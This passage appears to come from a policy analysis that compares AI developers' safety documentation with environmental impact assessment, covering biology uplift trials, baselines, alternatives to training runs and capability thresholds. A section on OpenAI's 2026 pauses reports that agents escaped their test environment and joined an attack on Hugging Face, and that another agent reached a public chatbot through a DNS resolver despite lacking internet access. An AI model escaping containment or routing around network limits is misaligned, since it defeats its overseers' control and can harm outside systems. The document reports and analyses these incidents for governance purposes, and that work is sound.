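The protocols written with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for those written with Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview working alone averaged 4.0. Anthropic reported that the Mythos Preview group did significantly better than the internet-only group. No participant produced a complete protocol, and the best protocol had two critical failures. Anthropic had decided to treat the result as notable if the group averaged fewer than 1.8 critical failures, which is well below the group's actual average.

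The trial compares the new model with the internet alone, which indicates what AI adds to ordinary research, and with an earlier model, which indicates what this release adds to existing AI. The written results report that the first difference was significant but give no average for the internet-only group, so readers can't tell from the text how large the difference was. That group had only six people, so one unusually good or bad biologist could also shift its average considerably.

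A baseline from an old trial is a poor substitute for a control group in the new one, because even small changes in conditions can confuse the comparison. In an earlier trial, participants using Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 critical failures, fewer than the later group using the newer Opus 4.6. But the earlier participants had four days instead of three, and Anthropic warns that such differences may have affected the results, so the comparison does not establish that the newer model was worse.

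Producing a working virus also takes much more than a good protocol. METR (2026) described a laboratory trial with the research organisation Active Site. In the summer of 2025 the researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. Over eight weeks the participants attempted basic molecular biology tasks that resemble steps in reconstructing a virus. There were signs that AI helped with individual steps, but it had no significant effect on whether participants completed all three core tasks. About 5.2 per cent of the AI group completed all three, compared with 6.6 per cent of the internet-only group.

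The control group makes this result informative because it shows that similar people finished the work without AI. If the researchers had reported only that a few novices with AI had finished, readers might well have blamed the AI. However, the trial used models from mid-2025, so it cannot show what a model released in late 2026 would add.

By contrast, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* reports a large effect on work done on a computer. Novices who used language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those who did not, and they beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four tests that allowed the comparison. The models often did better alone than with a novice using them, so the novices were not getting the most out of them. The two studies are compatible because laboratory work also depends on manual skill and practice, which a written answer can supply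 only in part, so a large effect on computer tasks may be smaller in the laboratory.

### Estimating the baseline without a control group

Trials with control groups are slow and expensive. According to Anthropic's September card, the company may omit uplift trials for models that do not advance the frontier when it thinks the results are unlikely to change its judgement. Some of its exercises use people's estimates instead of control groups.

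For Mythos 5, Anthropic formed six teams, each with a biologist and an expert in using language models. They had 16 hours to design a way to protect crops from an imaginary engineered disease. The biologists on three teams were specialists in plant disease, and those on the other three were general microbiologists. Two of the three general teams outperformed every specialist team. Graders estimated that the work would have taken between 40 and 95 working days without AI tools, averaging 72.5.

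Every team had the model, so the exercise tested whether it could close the gap between generalists and specialists. It could not directly measure how much the model improved either group's performance. For that, the card relies on the graders' judgment of what would have happened without the model. Experienced scientists can probably make a fair guess at how long a plan would take to write without it, but the graders never saw anyone write one that way.

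In the 5.2 card, which Mowshowitz quotes, graders estimated that reproducing the teams' submissions without Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days. For Opus 5.5, another Anthropic model, the corresponding estimate was 8.4 days. Thirteen of 16 participants in one scenario, and 14 of 16 in another, thought the task impossible in 16 hours without the model. These numbers suggest that the model helped. But "without Mythos 5.2" could mean without any AI or with the next best model, and the two would give different estimates. The graders' question in June was clearer because it specified a comparison with no AI tools at all.

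### Comparing a model with its predecessors

Much of the assessment in a system card compares the new model with earlier ones. Anthropic occasionally publishes a comprehensive risk report, and each system card then explains how the new model changes the report's conclusions. The August 2026 risk report, for instance, covered the company's models as of 15 July. In September, biology testers who had tried both models rated Mythos 5.1 as no more helpful than Mythos 5.

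This method saves work and shows whether a release has changed anything important. Its weakness is that small changes can accumulate. Mowshowitz considers the improvements in the 5.2 biology results modest and agrees with Anthropic that the model does not reach the next threshold, but he doubts that the method will give advance warning of the model that does. In 1995 the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described a similar problem, "shifting baseline syndrome". Each generation of scientists took the fish stocks at the start of its own career as normal, so a long decline looked like a series of small ones.

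The Code formally allows a company to show that a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model whose risks it has already assessed and found acceptable. Under the chapter by Samwald and colleagues, the company must not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause the harm. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk, and must have no known difference in design or safeguards that would make it more dangerous.

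If a model qualifies, the company may forgo independent external evaluation and, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, need not publish summaries of its Framework and Model Report. To qualify, the company needs detailed knowledge of the reference model. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an encyclopaedia article, notes that companies usually have such knowledge only about their own models. A company therefore usually cannot use a rival's model as the reference.

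The rule works well for a smaller or cheaper version of an existing model, where repeating every test would achieve little. But in EIA terms, a reference model is another project already approved, not a baseline. Even if two models have identical scores, the world around them may have changed since the company assessed the first one. For example, criminals may have learnt to use such models more effectively.

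The Code comes closer by requiring companies to collect "model-independent information" about each systemic risk, meaning information that does not depend on testing their own model. The methods include literature reviews and forecasts of general trends, as well as the incident studies, expert interviews and market comparisons that a company can do before training. A company that used all of these could write a respectable baseline. However, companies can choose which methods to use and how deeply to look, and the Code does not require them to combine the results into a description of the world without the model.

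### Defences and the future without the model

These comparisons focus on what people can do with a model. They provide much less information about the state of the defences, which may determine whether harm follows.

In an invented example from cybersecurity, a software company publishes a repair for a flaw, and attackers study the repair to work out how to exploit computers that have not yet installed it. This takes them 20 days, and a new model cuts it to two. If a hospital installs repairs after 30 days, attackers can now break in for 28 days instead of 10. A bank that installs them within a day is not exposed with or without the model. The model's ability is the same in both cases, so an assessor who knew only that ability could not predict the effect.

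Biology has similar unknowns. Companies that make DNA to order can screen orders for dangerous sequences, and Anthropic tests whether its models can design fragments that evade this screening but still assemble into a virus. Mythos 5.1 met all the test's criteria for one of ten viruses. This result gives some information about one defence, but the real-world effect also depends on how many DNA suppliers screen their orders and how quickly health authorities would notice an outbreak. Anthropic plans to drop the test because it increasingly doubts that the scores indicate whether the designs would work.

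The company acknowledged in the Mythos Preview card that how much real risk follows from measured uplift depends on factors that are hard to quantify, including practical laboratory skill and the difficulty of obtaining materials. It was supporting longer studies of some of these factors. A company cannot be expected to survey every hospital's computers or every DNA supplier. In an EIA, member states must, if necessary, make sure that authorities share relevant information with the project developer. AI developers would benefit from a similar arrangement, since governments probably know more about the state of biosecurity than developers do.

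Forecasts of the world without the model are rarer than descriptions of the present. The six-month outlook in a Model Report covers the company's own plans for the model. It doesn't have to include an estimate of when a rival would reach the same ability, or of whether better defences would arrive first.

### A baseline that moves

The choice of baseline can decide whether a risk looks large or small, as some invented figures show. Suppose the yearly chance of a certain harm is 1.0 per cent in a world with no AI. With the models already on sale it is 1.5 per cent, and once a new model joins them it is 1.6 per cent. The risk that the new model adds is:

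- 1.6 − 1.5 = 0.1 percentage points, compared with the models already on sale
- 1.6 − 1.0 = 0.6 percentage points, compared with no AI

Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to what existing tools and models already make possible. If a company accepts an increase of at most 0.2 points, a model can pass when the baseline is the current market but add 0.6 points, three times the limit, when the baseline is no AI.

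The market baseline can miss cumulative increases, though it seems the more natural choice because the other models exist. Those models may have arrived in five successive releases that each added 0.1 points. Each would have passed the same test, and so would the next five. Some may also have come from the company now applying the test, which would then be counting its own earlier contribution as part of the background. In an EIA, the requirement to consider cumulative effects guards against this.

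The no-AI baseline has a different fault. It attributes to the new model 0.5 points of risk that would remain if the company cancelled the release. When used to decide on that release alone, it therefore overstates how much cancelling would reduce risk.

The forecast can also change the result. Suppose better defences would bring the risk down from 1.5 to 1.2 per cent next year without the new model, and to 1.3 per cent with it. The risk falls after the release, but it is still 0.1 points higher than it would have been without the model. If a rival would release an equivalent model three months later anyway, the first company adds those 0.1 points to the yearly risk for only a quarter of a year, or about 0.025 points in total. That figure depends on the rival going ahead, and the rival may be justifying its own plans by assuming that the first company will release.

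Some companies avoid a moving baseline by fixing a date. In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic measured uplift against what people could achieve with the tools available in 2023, when AI models were much less capable. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (version 2) uses the tools available in 2021 for its "High" threshold in biology. A fixed date keeps a series of small gains from being absorbed into the baseline. It is harder to apply in an experiment, though, because nobody can give a control group the internet of 2023. Participants in 2026 may come across AI-written pages or search engines that use AI. A fixed baseline also leaves out any improvements in defences since that date.

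A company can report both figures instead of choosing between them, and the decision requires both. The increase over the current market bears on whether cancelling one release would help, while the increase since a fixed early date shows how much danger the industry has added in total.

### When rivals release comparable models

Several frameworks apply marginal risk to safeguards as well as to measurement. The most explicit clause is in version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. If another company releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements in that area. It must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other company's.

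Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contained a similar provision, which allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent protection, because Anthropic's own addition to the risk would then be small. In return, Anthropic promised to acknowledge the overall level of risk and make the case for regulation to the US government. Version 3.0, from February 2026, gave competitors a larger role. Anthropic committed to match or exceed their safety efforts, and to delay development if it believed that it led the field and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

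Google DeepMind warned in version 2.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. Meta's 2025 framework built a comparison with the situation without the model into its threshold, which depended on whether the model would "uniquely enable" a particular catastrophe. A model that only offered what other tools already did would not meet that threshold.

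The case for such clauses is that a safeguard achieves little if attackers can easily use another model, yet it may still obstruct a vaccine researcher whose legitimate questions resemble dangerous ones. A careful company that is alone in keeping strict safeguards could also lose customers to a careless one, and so lose some of its influence over how the industry develops.

This is persuasive where the other model is freely available and equally capable. A company would have to judge that from outside, often without access to the rival's safeguards or test results, and would have a commercial interest in the answer. Two models with similar scores may differ in price, reliability and number of users, and a safeguard that deters an impatient amateur can be worth having even if a determined expert would switch to another model. The rival may also repair its safeguards a month later, after the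 first company has relaxed its own.

A more general objection is that the clauses could start a race to the bottom, with each company citing the last one to relax. OpenAI's condition that it stay more protective than the rival limits this. If two companies had the same clause, and the first lowered its safeguards while staying above the second, the second could not cite that change to go lower. But the clause does not restrain a company that has no such rule, and the condition is a low standard when the rival has almost no protection.

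In EIA screening, a river that already fails environmental standards is a reason to examine the next factory more carefully, because the river can absorb less. Under the clauses on rivals, by contrast, dangerous models already on the market can become a reason for the next company to do less. The cases differ because a second factory adds its waste to the first one's, while an attacker may need only one capable model. But this difference supports the clauses only to the extent that the models are substitutes for each other, and a company that relies on such a clause should have to show that they are.

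### Rating for the description and the baseline

| Question | Description of the model | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| **Is the content there?** | Partly supplied: public documents explain the purpose and versions, but size, computation and energy appear only in the Code's form | Partly supplied: trials and comparisons cover the present, with little on defences and no required forecast without the model |
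| **Does it come before the decision?** | Partly supplied: companies must complete it by release, not before training | Partly supplied: the comparisons need a trained model, although a company could study defences and trends earlier |
| **Who receives it?** | Partly supplied: authorities can request the figures, while the public gets a general description | Partly supplied: the public sees selected trial results, and the AI Office receives the risk analysis in the Model Report |

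## Comparing alternatives, including not proceeding

The Espoo Convention and the European Union's directive also require an assessment report to cover reasonable alternatives to the developer's proposal, though only Espoo explicitly mentions the no-action alternative. Under the directive, alternatives may differ in such things as design, technology, location, size or scale.

The United States has had such a rule the longest. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to write a detailed statement on major actions that would significantly affect the environment. According to *National Environmental Policy Act*, a guide from the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), the statement must cover alternatives and any "irreversible and irretrievable commitments of resources". Since a 2023 amendment, agencies have had to study a reasonable range of alternatives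 that are technically and economically feasible and meet the purpose of the proposal. They must also analyse any environmental harm that would result from not going ahead (the no-action alternative).

The US Supreme Court held in 1980 that NEPA does not oblige an agency to choose the least damaging option. Courts have instead enforced the procedure. ACUS notes that agencies frequently lost cases over missing or inadequate statements and that courts then blocked the projects until the agencies complied, though the Supreme Court has recently made such challenges harder. An agency could therefore choose a more damaging road without losing in court, provided it had studied the alternatives properly.

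### What makes an alternative reasonable

A reasonable alternative is one that the developer could carry out and that would serve the project's purpose, so how the developer words that purpose strongly affects which alternatives qualify. A company that wants "to supply 400 megawatts of electricity" has to consider wind farms, other sites, and a smaller plant combined with energy savings. Few alternatives qualify if the stated purpose is "to build a 400-megawatt gas-fired plant on its land at the estuary".

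A US appeals court rejected a purpose of this kind as too narrow in *Simmons v. United States Army Corps of Engineers* (1997). The city of Marion, Illinois, wanted to dam a creek to supply itself and a neighbouring water district. The Corps defined the purpose as supplying both from a single source, so it never properly studied using two separate sources.

Project developers can also fill the list of alternatives with options that nobody would choose. A firm that wants to build beside a wetland might compare that site only with one in a nature reserve and another on a flood plain. The wetland site then looks best, but the firm never considered a disused industrial estate ten kilometres away. Developers can instead list options that barely differ, such as three positions for the same chimney. An authority has the best chance of catching either problem during scoping, before the firm has invested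 in one design.

The wording of the purpose would matter just as much for AI. If the purpose of Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 is to solve problems that no existing model can solve, a smaller model fails by definition. If the purpose is to help engineers and scientists with their work, a smaller model might be enough for most of them, and an assessment report would have to consider one.

### Alternatives to a training run

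The table applies these ideas to the invented model with 500 billion parameters, which the company plans to start training in March and release in October.

| Alternative | Example | Nearest material in the AI documents |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | 200 billion parameters, which cuts the computation from 6 × 10²⁵ to 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Scores for the company's other models, which system cards use to measure progress |
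| Narrower model | Training data without specialised virology | The Code lists data filtering as a possible safety measure |
| Different training method | Less training on long tasks that the model carries out alone | The Model Report describes the method the company used |
| Delayed run | A start in September, after the company has improved its containment | Stop conditions, and OpenAI's statements about its pauses |
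| Restricted release | Access only for vetted organisations | The Code lists staged access, and Anthropic offers Mythos 5.2 this way |
| No run | The company keeps selling its existing models | Stop conditions |

To compare these options, a company would have to estimate the benefits and harms of each in the same terms, including any harm before release. The estimates for untrained models would be rough. But a company that already sells several models has test results for the smaller ones, and it can use small training runs to predict how a larger one will behave. Comparing a general release with a restricted one is easier because the model is the same in both cases.

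Some invented figures illustrate what such a comparison could reveal. Each is the number of percentage points an option would add to the yearly chance of a serious incident.

| Option | Through users | Through theft or accidents inside the company | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full run, general release | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| Full run, restricted release | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Smaller model, general release | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

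The restricted release and the smaller model have the same total, but they are different choices. Restricting the release does nothing about accidents during training, but the company can decide on it late and reverse it afterwards. It has to choose the smaller model before training starts. A restricted release gives vetted organisations the full model, while the smaller model gives everyone a weaker one.

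### Stop conditions

Safety frameworks address the option of not proceeding mainly through stop conditions, which most of the policies in METR's survey contain. Under version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, recommends the level and type of safeguards a model needs, and OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation. By then the model usually exists, so they discuss how much protection it needs, not whether the company should have trained a different one.

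Measure 4.2 of the Code similarly allows companies to proceed only if a model's systemic risks are acceptable. If they are not, according to Samwald and colleagues, the company must take steps such as withholding the model from the market, limiting its licences, or withdrawing or recalling it. It must also add safeguards and reassess the risks before proceeding.

A stop condition tests one option against a fixed limit, while an EIA compares several options with one another. The limit is valuable because it can rule out every version of a project, which NEPA cannot do, but it gives a company little reason to look for a safer option once the planned one has passed. If the limit in the invented example were 0.2 points, all three options would pass, and Measure 4.2 would give the company no reason to prefer the two that add less than half as much risk as the third.

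In the Model Report, the company must justify why the risks are acceptable, state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, and explain how it decided to proceed. It must also say whether outsiders, such as governments, influenced the decision. This comes close to the directive's "main reasons for selecting the chosen option", but a company can supply all of it without describing an option it rejected.

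OpenAI's proposals for documenting risk before a run continues also have no heading for alternatives to the run. The initial guidelines, which OpenAI published in September, cover technical safeguards, operational practices and investigations of misalignment incidents.

### One model, two releases

The AI documents come closest to comparing alternatives in decisions about release. Anthropic could have released a single version of its 5.2 model to everyone. It offers Mythos separately instead, so a vaccine researcher can apply for help that Fable might refuse, and Anthropic does not have to loosen the safeguards for everyone else.

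The Code treats this kind of arrangement as a safety mitigation. The examples in Samwald and colleagues' chapter include limiting access to vetted users, expanding it gradually as the company monitors the results, and not making the model's parameters available for download at first. A company can close an online service but cannot recall files that people have already copied, so releasing the parameters would be an irreversible commitment of the sort that NEPA requires agencies to identify.

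The Model Report must describe each version that the company releases or uses, and how the versions differ in safeguards and systemic risk. It must also compare the model's risk when safeguards are in place to its risk when testers have elicited its full capabilities. For a release like Anthropic's, the AI Office should therefore be able to see what risk the looser safeguards on Mythos add.

An alternatives section would also include the plausible options the company turned down. For instance, Anthropic could have released only Fable, offered Mythos to cybersecurity organisations but not to biologists, or kept its previous models on sale for another six months. Graders estimated how long the biology teams' work would take without each model. Those estimates could help show what customers would lose, and what attackers would be denied, if the company stayed with a weaker model. The company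 already has much of the evidence, but the Code does not require the company to use it this way.

Staged access can also begin inside a company. OpenAI only partly restored staff access to its model for long-running tasks, after adding monitoring of whole sequences of actions and giving users more control.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI twice paused some of its most advanced training in 2026. The first pause followed the July attack on Hugging Face. Thousands of agents had escaped from their test environment, and hundreds of them took part in the attack. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the company discovered the attack on 20 July and moved to shut the agents down.

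OpenAI described its response in a statement on 18 August. Immediately after the incident, it stopped frontier models in its research clusters from doing any work that involved executing code or using tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a limited and more secure way to execute code, then reviewed the remaining work case by case. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, a pause that Kahn dates to late July. The company gave the attack and its early evidence about Astra's cyber capability as reasons. When it published the statement, many of Astra's training and evaluation workloads were still paused, along with the largest planned run.

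An incident on 20 September triggered the second pause. An agent being tested on searching for information was not supposed to have internet access, but it could reach a DNS resolver, a service that translates web addresses into the numerical addresses computers use, and used it to send queries to a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped running its most capable models altogether. According to Kahn, it said the pause would last until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had run more simulated attacks on the system. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October, after 11 days.

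Both pauses were delays, since OpenAI always intended to continue. The August statement contains part of what an alternatives section needs. In it, OpenAI explains why it slowed down, mentions the smaller runs it carried out in the meantime, acknowledges that slowing down delayed research, and estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computation being monitored. But OpenAI did not compare a two-week pause with a longer one, or consider replacing the largest run permanently with a smaller one.

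Comparing pauses of different lengths might have been useful, because another agent escaped within two months of the first pause. Kahn takes this escape as a sign that the security improvements were insufficient. It does not prove that two weeks was the wrong choice, since the company might have missed the DNS route in a longer pause too. For the September pause, the published condition for resuming was that the repair worked. The condition did not require the company to decide whether the same run was still the best option.

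### The argument that a rival would build it anyway

AI companies often defend their work by arguing that others would do it if they did not. If a competitor will train a similar model within months, cancelling a training run would give up the benefits and remove little of the danger. In that case, a no-action alternative that assumed no such model would be built would be unrealistic.

The companies also give reasons for staying at the frontier themselves. OpenAI's 2018 Charter stated that the company had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities to address AI's effects on society, because policy and safety advocacy would not be enough. Anthropic's essay *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) argued that some of the most serious problems may appear only in very capable systems, so researchers need access to such systems to study them. In *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build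 more capable AI* (late 2026), OpenAI added that a company holding back on its own can lose ground to competitors. If only careful companies stop, more reckless ones could end up leading the field.

Applicants for mines and power stations have long made the same argument about substitution. In *WildEarth Guardians v. Bureau of Land Management* (2017), a US appeals court examined an assessment of four coal leases in Wyoming. The Bureau had included a no-action alternative but assumed that other mines would supply the same amount of coal, so refusing the leases would make no real difference to emissions. The court called this assumption irrational because removing a large source of coal would raise its price, and some power stations would then burn less.

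An Australian court reached a similar view in 2019 when it refused permission for the Rocky Hill coal mine. The judge found that the company had not shown that another mine would take its place. He added that an unacceptable effect does not become acceptable because a hypothetical project might also cause it.

These cases suggest estimating substitution, which is how much of a project's output others would supply if it did not proceed. If a mine would produce 10 million tonnes of coal a year, and other mines would produce 7 million tonnes more without it, the mine adds 3 million tonnes to the total. Its developer would misstate the effect by counting either all 10 million tonnes or none. For an AI model, the estimate would also have to include how long a rival would take to release a similar model and how good the rival's safeguards would be.

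The argument that cancelling a project prevents little harm because a substitute would replace it is stronger for AI misuse than for coal. An attacker can switch to a rival's equivalent model if its safeguards are equally weak. If the rival's safeguards are worse, cancelling the first model could increase the harm, as long as users would otherwise have chosen the safer model.

But the argument is much weaker for accidents inside a company. If OpenAI had not been running those agents in July, that attack on Hugging Face would not have happened, and a competitor would have had to make its own mistake to cause another. The chances of an escape increase as more companies train such models. A run may also lead competitors to speed up their own work to keep pace, an effect that a company leaves out if it assumes its rivals' plans are fixed.

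The two defences are also in some tension. A company that says its presence at the frontier improves the whole industry can't easily say that its absence would change nothing. Both claims could be true if the company influences safety practice without affecting how fast capabilities advance, but it would need evidence for that. A company leading the field would find this harder to show than one a year behind, because nobody else has yet built what the leader is planning.

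Anthropic has treated delay as a real option. According to *Core Views on AI Safety*, the company trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and initially used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began deploying Claude once the gap between the model and the best public systems had narrowed. Anthropic clearly thought the timing of its release mattered, even though other companies were working on similar models.

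The case for carrying on also assumes that each company acts alone. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* describes OpenAI's proposal for shared thresholds that companies could not pass without showing that their safeguards were adequate. OpenAI has also called for governments to change companies' incentives and help with monitoring and coordination. Another alternative is to delay a run until competitors accept the same condition, and the objection about losing ground is much weaker in that case.

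A joint pause is more realistic for frontier AI than for coal mines because only a few companies can train a frontier model, although an agreement would have to include the foreign ones. An assessment report could compare a joint pause with a pause by one company and estimate how likely the others are to join.

### Rating for the alternatives

| Question | Whether to train, and what | How to release |
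|---|---|---|
| **Is the content there?** | Missing: stop conditions set limits, but the documents do not compare the planned run with another run or with none | Partly supplied: the Model Report compares the versions a company releases or uses, but need not cover the options it rejected |
| **Does it come before the decision?** | Missing: companies do not have to compare alternatives before training | Supplied: the Model Report must be ready before the model goes on the market |
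| **Who receives it?** | Missing: any comparison a company makes can stay inside the company | Partly supplied: the AI Office receives the differences in risk, while the public may see only a description of the versions |

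## Predicting the effects and judging whether they are significant

After describing the project, the baseline and the options, an assessor must predict the effects of each option. Many of these effects will be minor, so the assessor also judges which are significant, meaning serious enough to matter for the decision.

Article 3 of the European Union's directive requires the prediction to cover people's health, wildlife, land, water, air, climate, property, cultural heritage and landscape. It must also cover how these interact. For example, draining a marsh harms its birds and may also remove a village's protection against floods. The AI documents cover far fewer kinds of harm and concentrate on those that could be catastrophic.

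### The risks each document covers

The table compares the four risks that the Code always requires companies to examine with the three best-known company policies. Anthropic's column follows its August 2026 risk report, OpenAI's follows version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's follows version 3.0 of the Frontier Safety Framework.

| The Code | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
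|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | Chemical and biological weapons | Biological and chemical; nuclear and radiological under study | All four |
| Loss of control | Misalignment in high-stakes settings; automated AI research | AI self-improvement; several related abilities under study | Misalignment; automated AI research |
| Offensive cyber capability | Tested in system cards | Cybersecurity | Cyberattacks |
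| Harmful manipulation | Influence campaigns tested in system cards | Not a tracked category | Harmful manipulation |

(Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend.)

Discrimination, privacy, mental health, lost jobs and energy use appear in none of these columns. In an appendix to the Code, though, Samwald and colleagues list examples that companies must draw on when they look for further systemic risks, including risks to privacy, public mental health, economic security and the environment. But a company analyses such a risk in full only if it concludes that the risk is systemic, meaning that it is specific to the most advanced capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. Energy use would probably fail the first condition, since any large computation needs electricity. Bias in recruitment might fail it too, because much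 weaker models can also be biased.

A short list of harms makes sense because biologists and security experts who can test a frontier model are scarce, and a report that gave equal space to every possible harm could obscure the worst ones. Scoping serves the same purpose in an EIA, but a project developer can ask the authority for an opinion on scope, while an AI developer largely sets its own.

An EIA also reports positive effects. AI developers publish a model's benefits separately from its risks, usually in the launch announcement. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) mentions software migrations that engineers could not otherwise have completed and a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem produced in 30 hours. These may be real benefits, but companies pick such examples to sell a product. They are not estimates of how much good a release would do, so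 nobody can weigh them against the risks in the system card.

Effects abroad get little separate attention. A model offered online can reach users in most countries on its first day, yet the Code's definition of systemic risk depends on the EU market. A cyberattack whose effects stayed within Kenya would not by itself meet that definition, although under Espoo's approach Kenya would be an affected state.

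### What a data centre's EIA covers

Another assessment may cover some of the missing environmental effects. The directive's project lists do not name data centres, but Annex II includes industrial estates and urban development, and a data centre could qualify as either. If it has its own gas turbines with a heat output of at least 300 megawatts, those fall under Annex I. The resulting report would examine electricity use, cooling water, noise and generator exhaust, among other things.

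That report would not cover the models. The applicant may not know which models its customers will train there, and many of them will not exist yet. Companies can train a dozen models in one building or spread a single training run over several.

*The Global Landscape of Environmental AI Regulation* (Ebert, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar limit in environmental rules for data centres. Most of these rules cover whole facilities and do not separate AI from other computing. Two data centres can therefore report the same emissions even if one runs an efficient search service and the other runs models that use far more energy per query. In the EU, data centres of 500 kilowatts or more report to a central database, which publishes only aggregate figures.

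The energy used in a model's final training run is also only part of what an assessment would need to count. Ebert and colleagues cite an estimate that such runs made up only 5.7 per cent of OpenAI's reported computing budget in 2024, while research and development took 64.5 per cent. An assessment of one model would need a rule for dividing the energy used in experiments among models, much as an EIA for a factory needs a rule for how much of the traffic on a new access road to attribute to the factory.

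### How a capability threshold works

For the severe risks that they do cover, companies usually get from a feared event to a decision in five steps. An invented case in biology shows the sequence:

1. **Threat scenario.** The company describes how the harm might happen. Someone with a biology degree wants to grow a known pathogen and has bought the equipment, but the experiments keep failing.
2. **Dangerous ability.** The company works out what help would get this person past the obstacle. Here it is finding out why an experiment failed.
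3. **Test.** Evaluators give the model descriptions of failed experiments and score its diagnoses, or they run an uplift trial with and without the model.
4. **Threshold.** The company decides how good the help must be before it makes the scenario seriously more likely.
5. **Consequence.** If the model reaches the threshold, the company must add safeguards, such as filters on biology questions and stronger protection for the weights, or stop.

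The Code (Samwald et al.) has a similar structure. For each systemic risk, companies write scenarios and, in most cases, define tiers of capability. The Code requires the tiers to be measurable and at least one to be beyond what the model has reached. The company must also state in its Framework what safeguards each tier would need, so it has to think about the next tier before a model reaches it.

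The weak point is between steps 3 and 4. Companies write most thresholds in words, but tests produce scores, so someone has to decide which score meets a threshold. Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2, its second threshold for chemical and biological weapons. In the biology exercise, no report had yet scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The system card, as Mowshowitz quotes it, also described "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as overestimating how new a small variation was. He asks what higher score would have changed Anthropic's conclusion.

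A project developer would face the same objection if it called the noise from a new road acceptable without saying how many decibels would be too much. Noise often has an official limit, whereas the feasibility of a pathogen design has none, and a fixed score could mislead if the test later proved too easy. A company could still name the result that would make it reconsider, as Anthropic did for its April protocol trial.

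The gap matters more where the evidence is closer to the threshold. Mowshowitz rejects Anthropic's decision that the model had not reached the threshold for automated AI research. He cites METR's estimate that AI was speeding up research and development inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, had also revised that threshold and the one for new biological and chemical weapons. Revising a threshold can be reasonable when the old wording no longer fits the danger, but readers will trust the change more if it comes well before a model is due for testing.

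### Three thresholds for biological weapons

The wording varies between companies. These are the lower thresholds in the versions that METR surveyed in December 2025:

- **Anthropic** (version 2.2): the model can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to obtain and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.
- **OpenAI** (version 2): the model gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, enabling them to create known biological or chemical threats.
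- **Google DeepMind** (version 3.0): the model helps "low to medium resourced actors" in set scenarios, "resulting in additional expected harm at severe scale".

Anthropic has since replaced its version with separate thresholds for known and new chemical or biological weapons.

A model could meet one of these and not another. One that helps a chemistry student make a known toxin but gives no useful advice on spreading it might meet OpenAI's wording, which covers only creating the threat, but not Anthropic's, which includes deployment. An amateur with 50 million dollars to spend could count as a novice for OpenAI but have too many resources for Google DeepMind's category.

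Google DeepMind's wording comes closest to an EIA because expected harm combines how likely an event is with how bad it would be. But the company still has to test what the model can do and then infer the harm from the results. The other two thresholds describe help that someone could receive, but don't specify how many people would seek it.

### Significance in an EIA

Annex III of the European Union's directive lists the characteristics of an impact that an authority must consider when deciding whether a smaller project needs an assessment. Assessors consider much the same characteristics when they judge significance in the assessment report. The table applies the main ones to a hypothetical dam and to AI.

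| Characteristic | Example for a dam | In a capability threshold | In other AI documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude and extent | 400 hectares of farmland, home to 900 people | Assumed in the scenario, often as "severe" or "catastrophic" harm | Severity estimate in the Model Report |
| Probability | Yearly chance that a flood overtops the dam | Usually outside the test | Probability estimate in the Model Report; verbal ratings in Anthropic's risk report |
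| Onset and duration | A flood within hours, silt building up over decades | Usually outside the test | The Code lists speed among the features of systemic risks |
| Reversibility | Crops grow back, but a drowned village is lost | Usually outside the test | Also in the Code's list; Anthropic's risk report separates reversible from irreversible threats |

A capability threshold therefore covers less than a judgment of significance. Suppose, hypothetically, that 20 groups a year try to carry out a certain attack, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, and a new model raises that chance to 5 in 1,000. The expected number of successful attacks rises from 0.02 to 0.10 a year, an increase of 0.08. If only two groups a year try, the increase is 0.008, a tenth as much. The model has the same ability in both cases and would get the same score in the same test.

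Companies can defend asking the narrower question of what a model is able to do. There are no past AI-assisted pandemics on record from which to calculate a rate, and an invented probability can look more scientific than it is. A company can test a model's abilities now and act when the model reaches a threshold, before anyone has attempted an attack. Acting that early is right when a single successful attack could kill thousands.

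The missing terms still affect the decision. Two models that cross the same threshold may need different treatment if one has a thousand vetted users and the other has a hundred million anonymous ones. Large dams seldom fail, so engineers face a milder version of this problem. They estimate a range for the chance of failure from the spillway, the gates and the flood record. An AI developer could do the same using the number of likely attackers, the steps they must complete and the chance of failing at each.

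### Documents that estimate likelihood and severity

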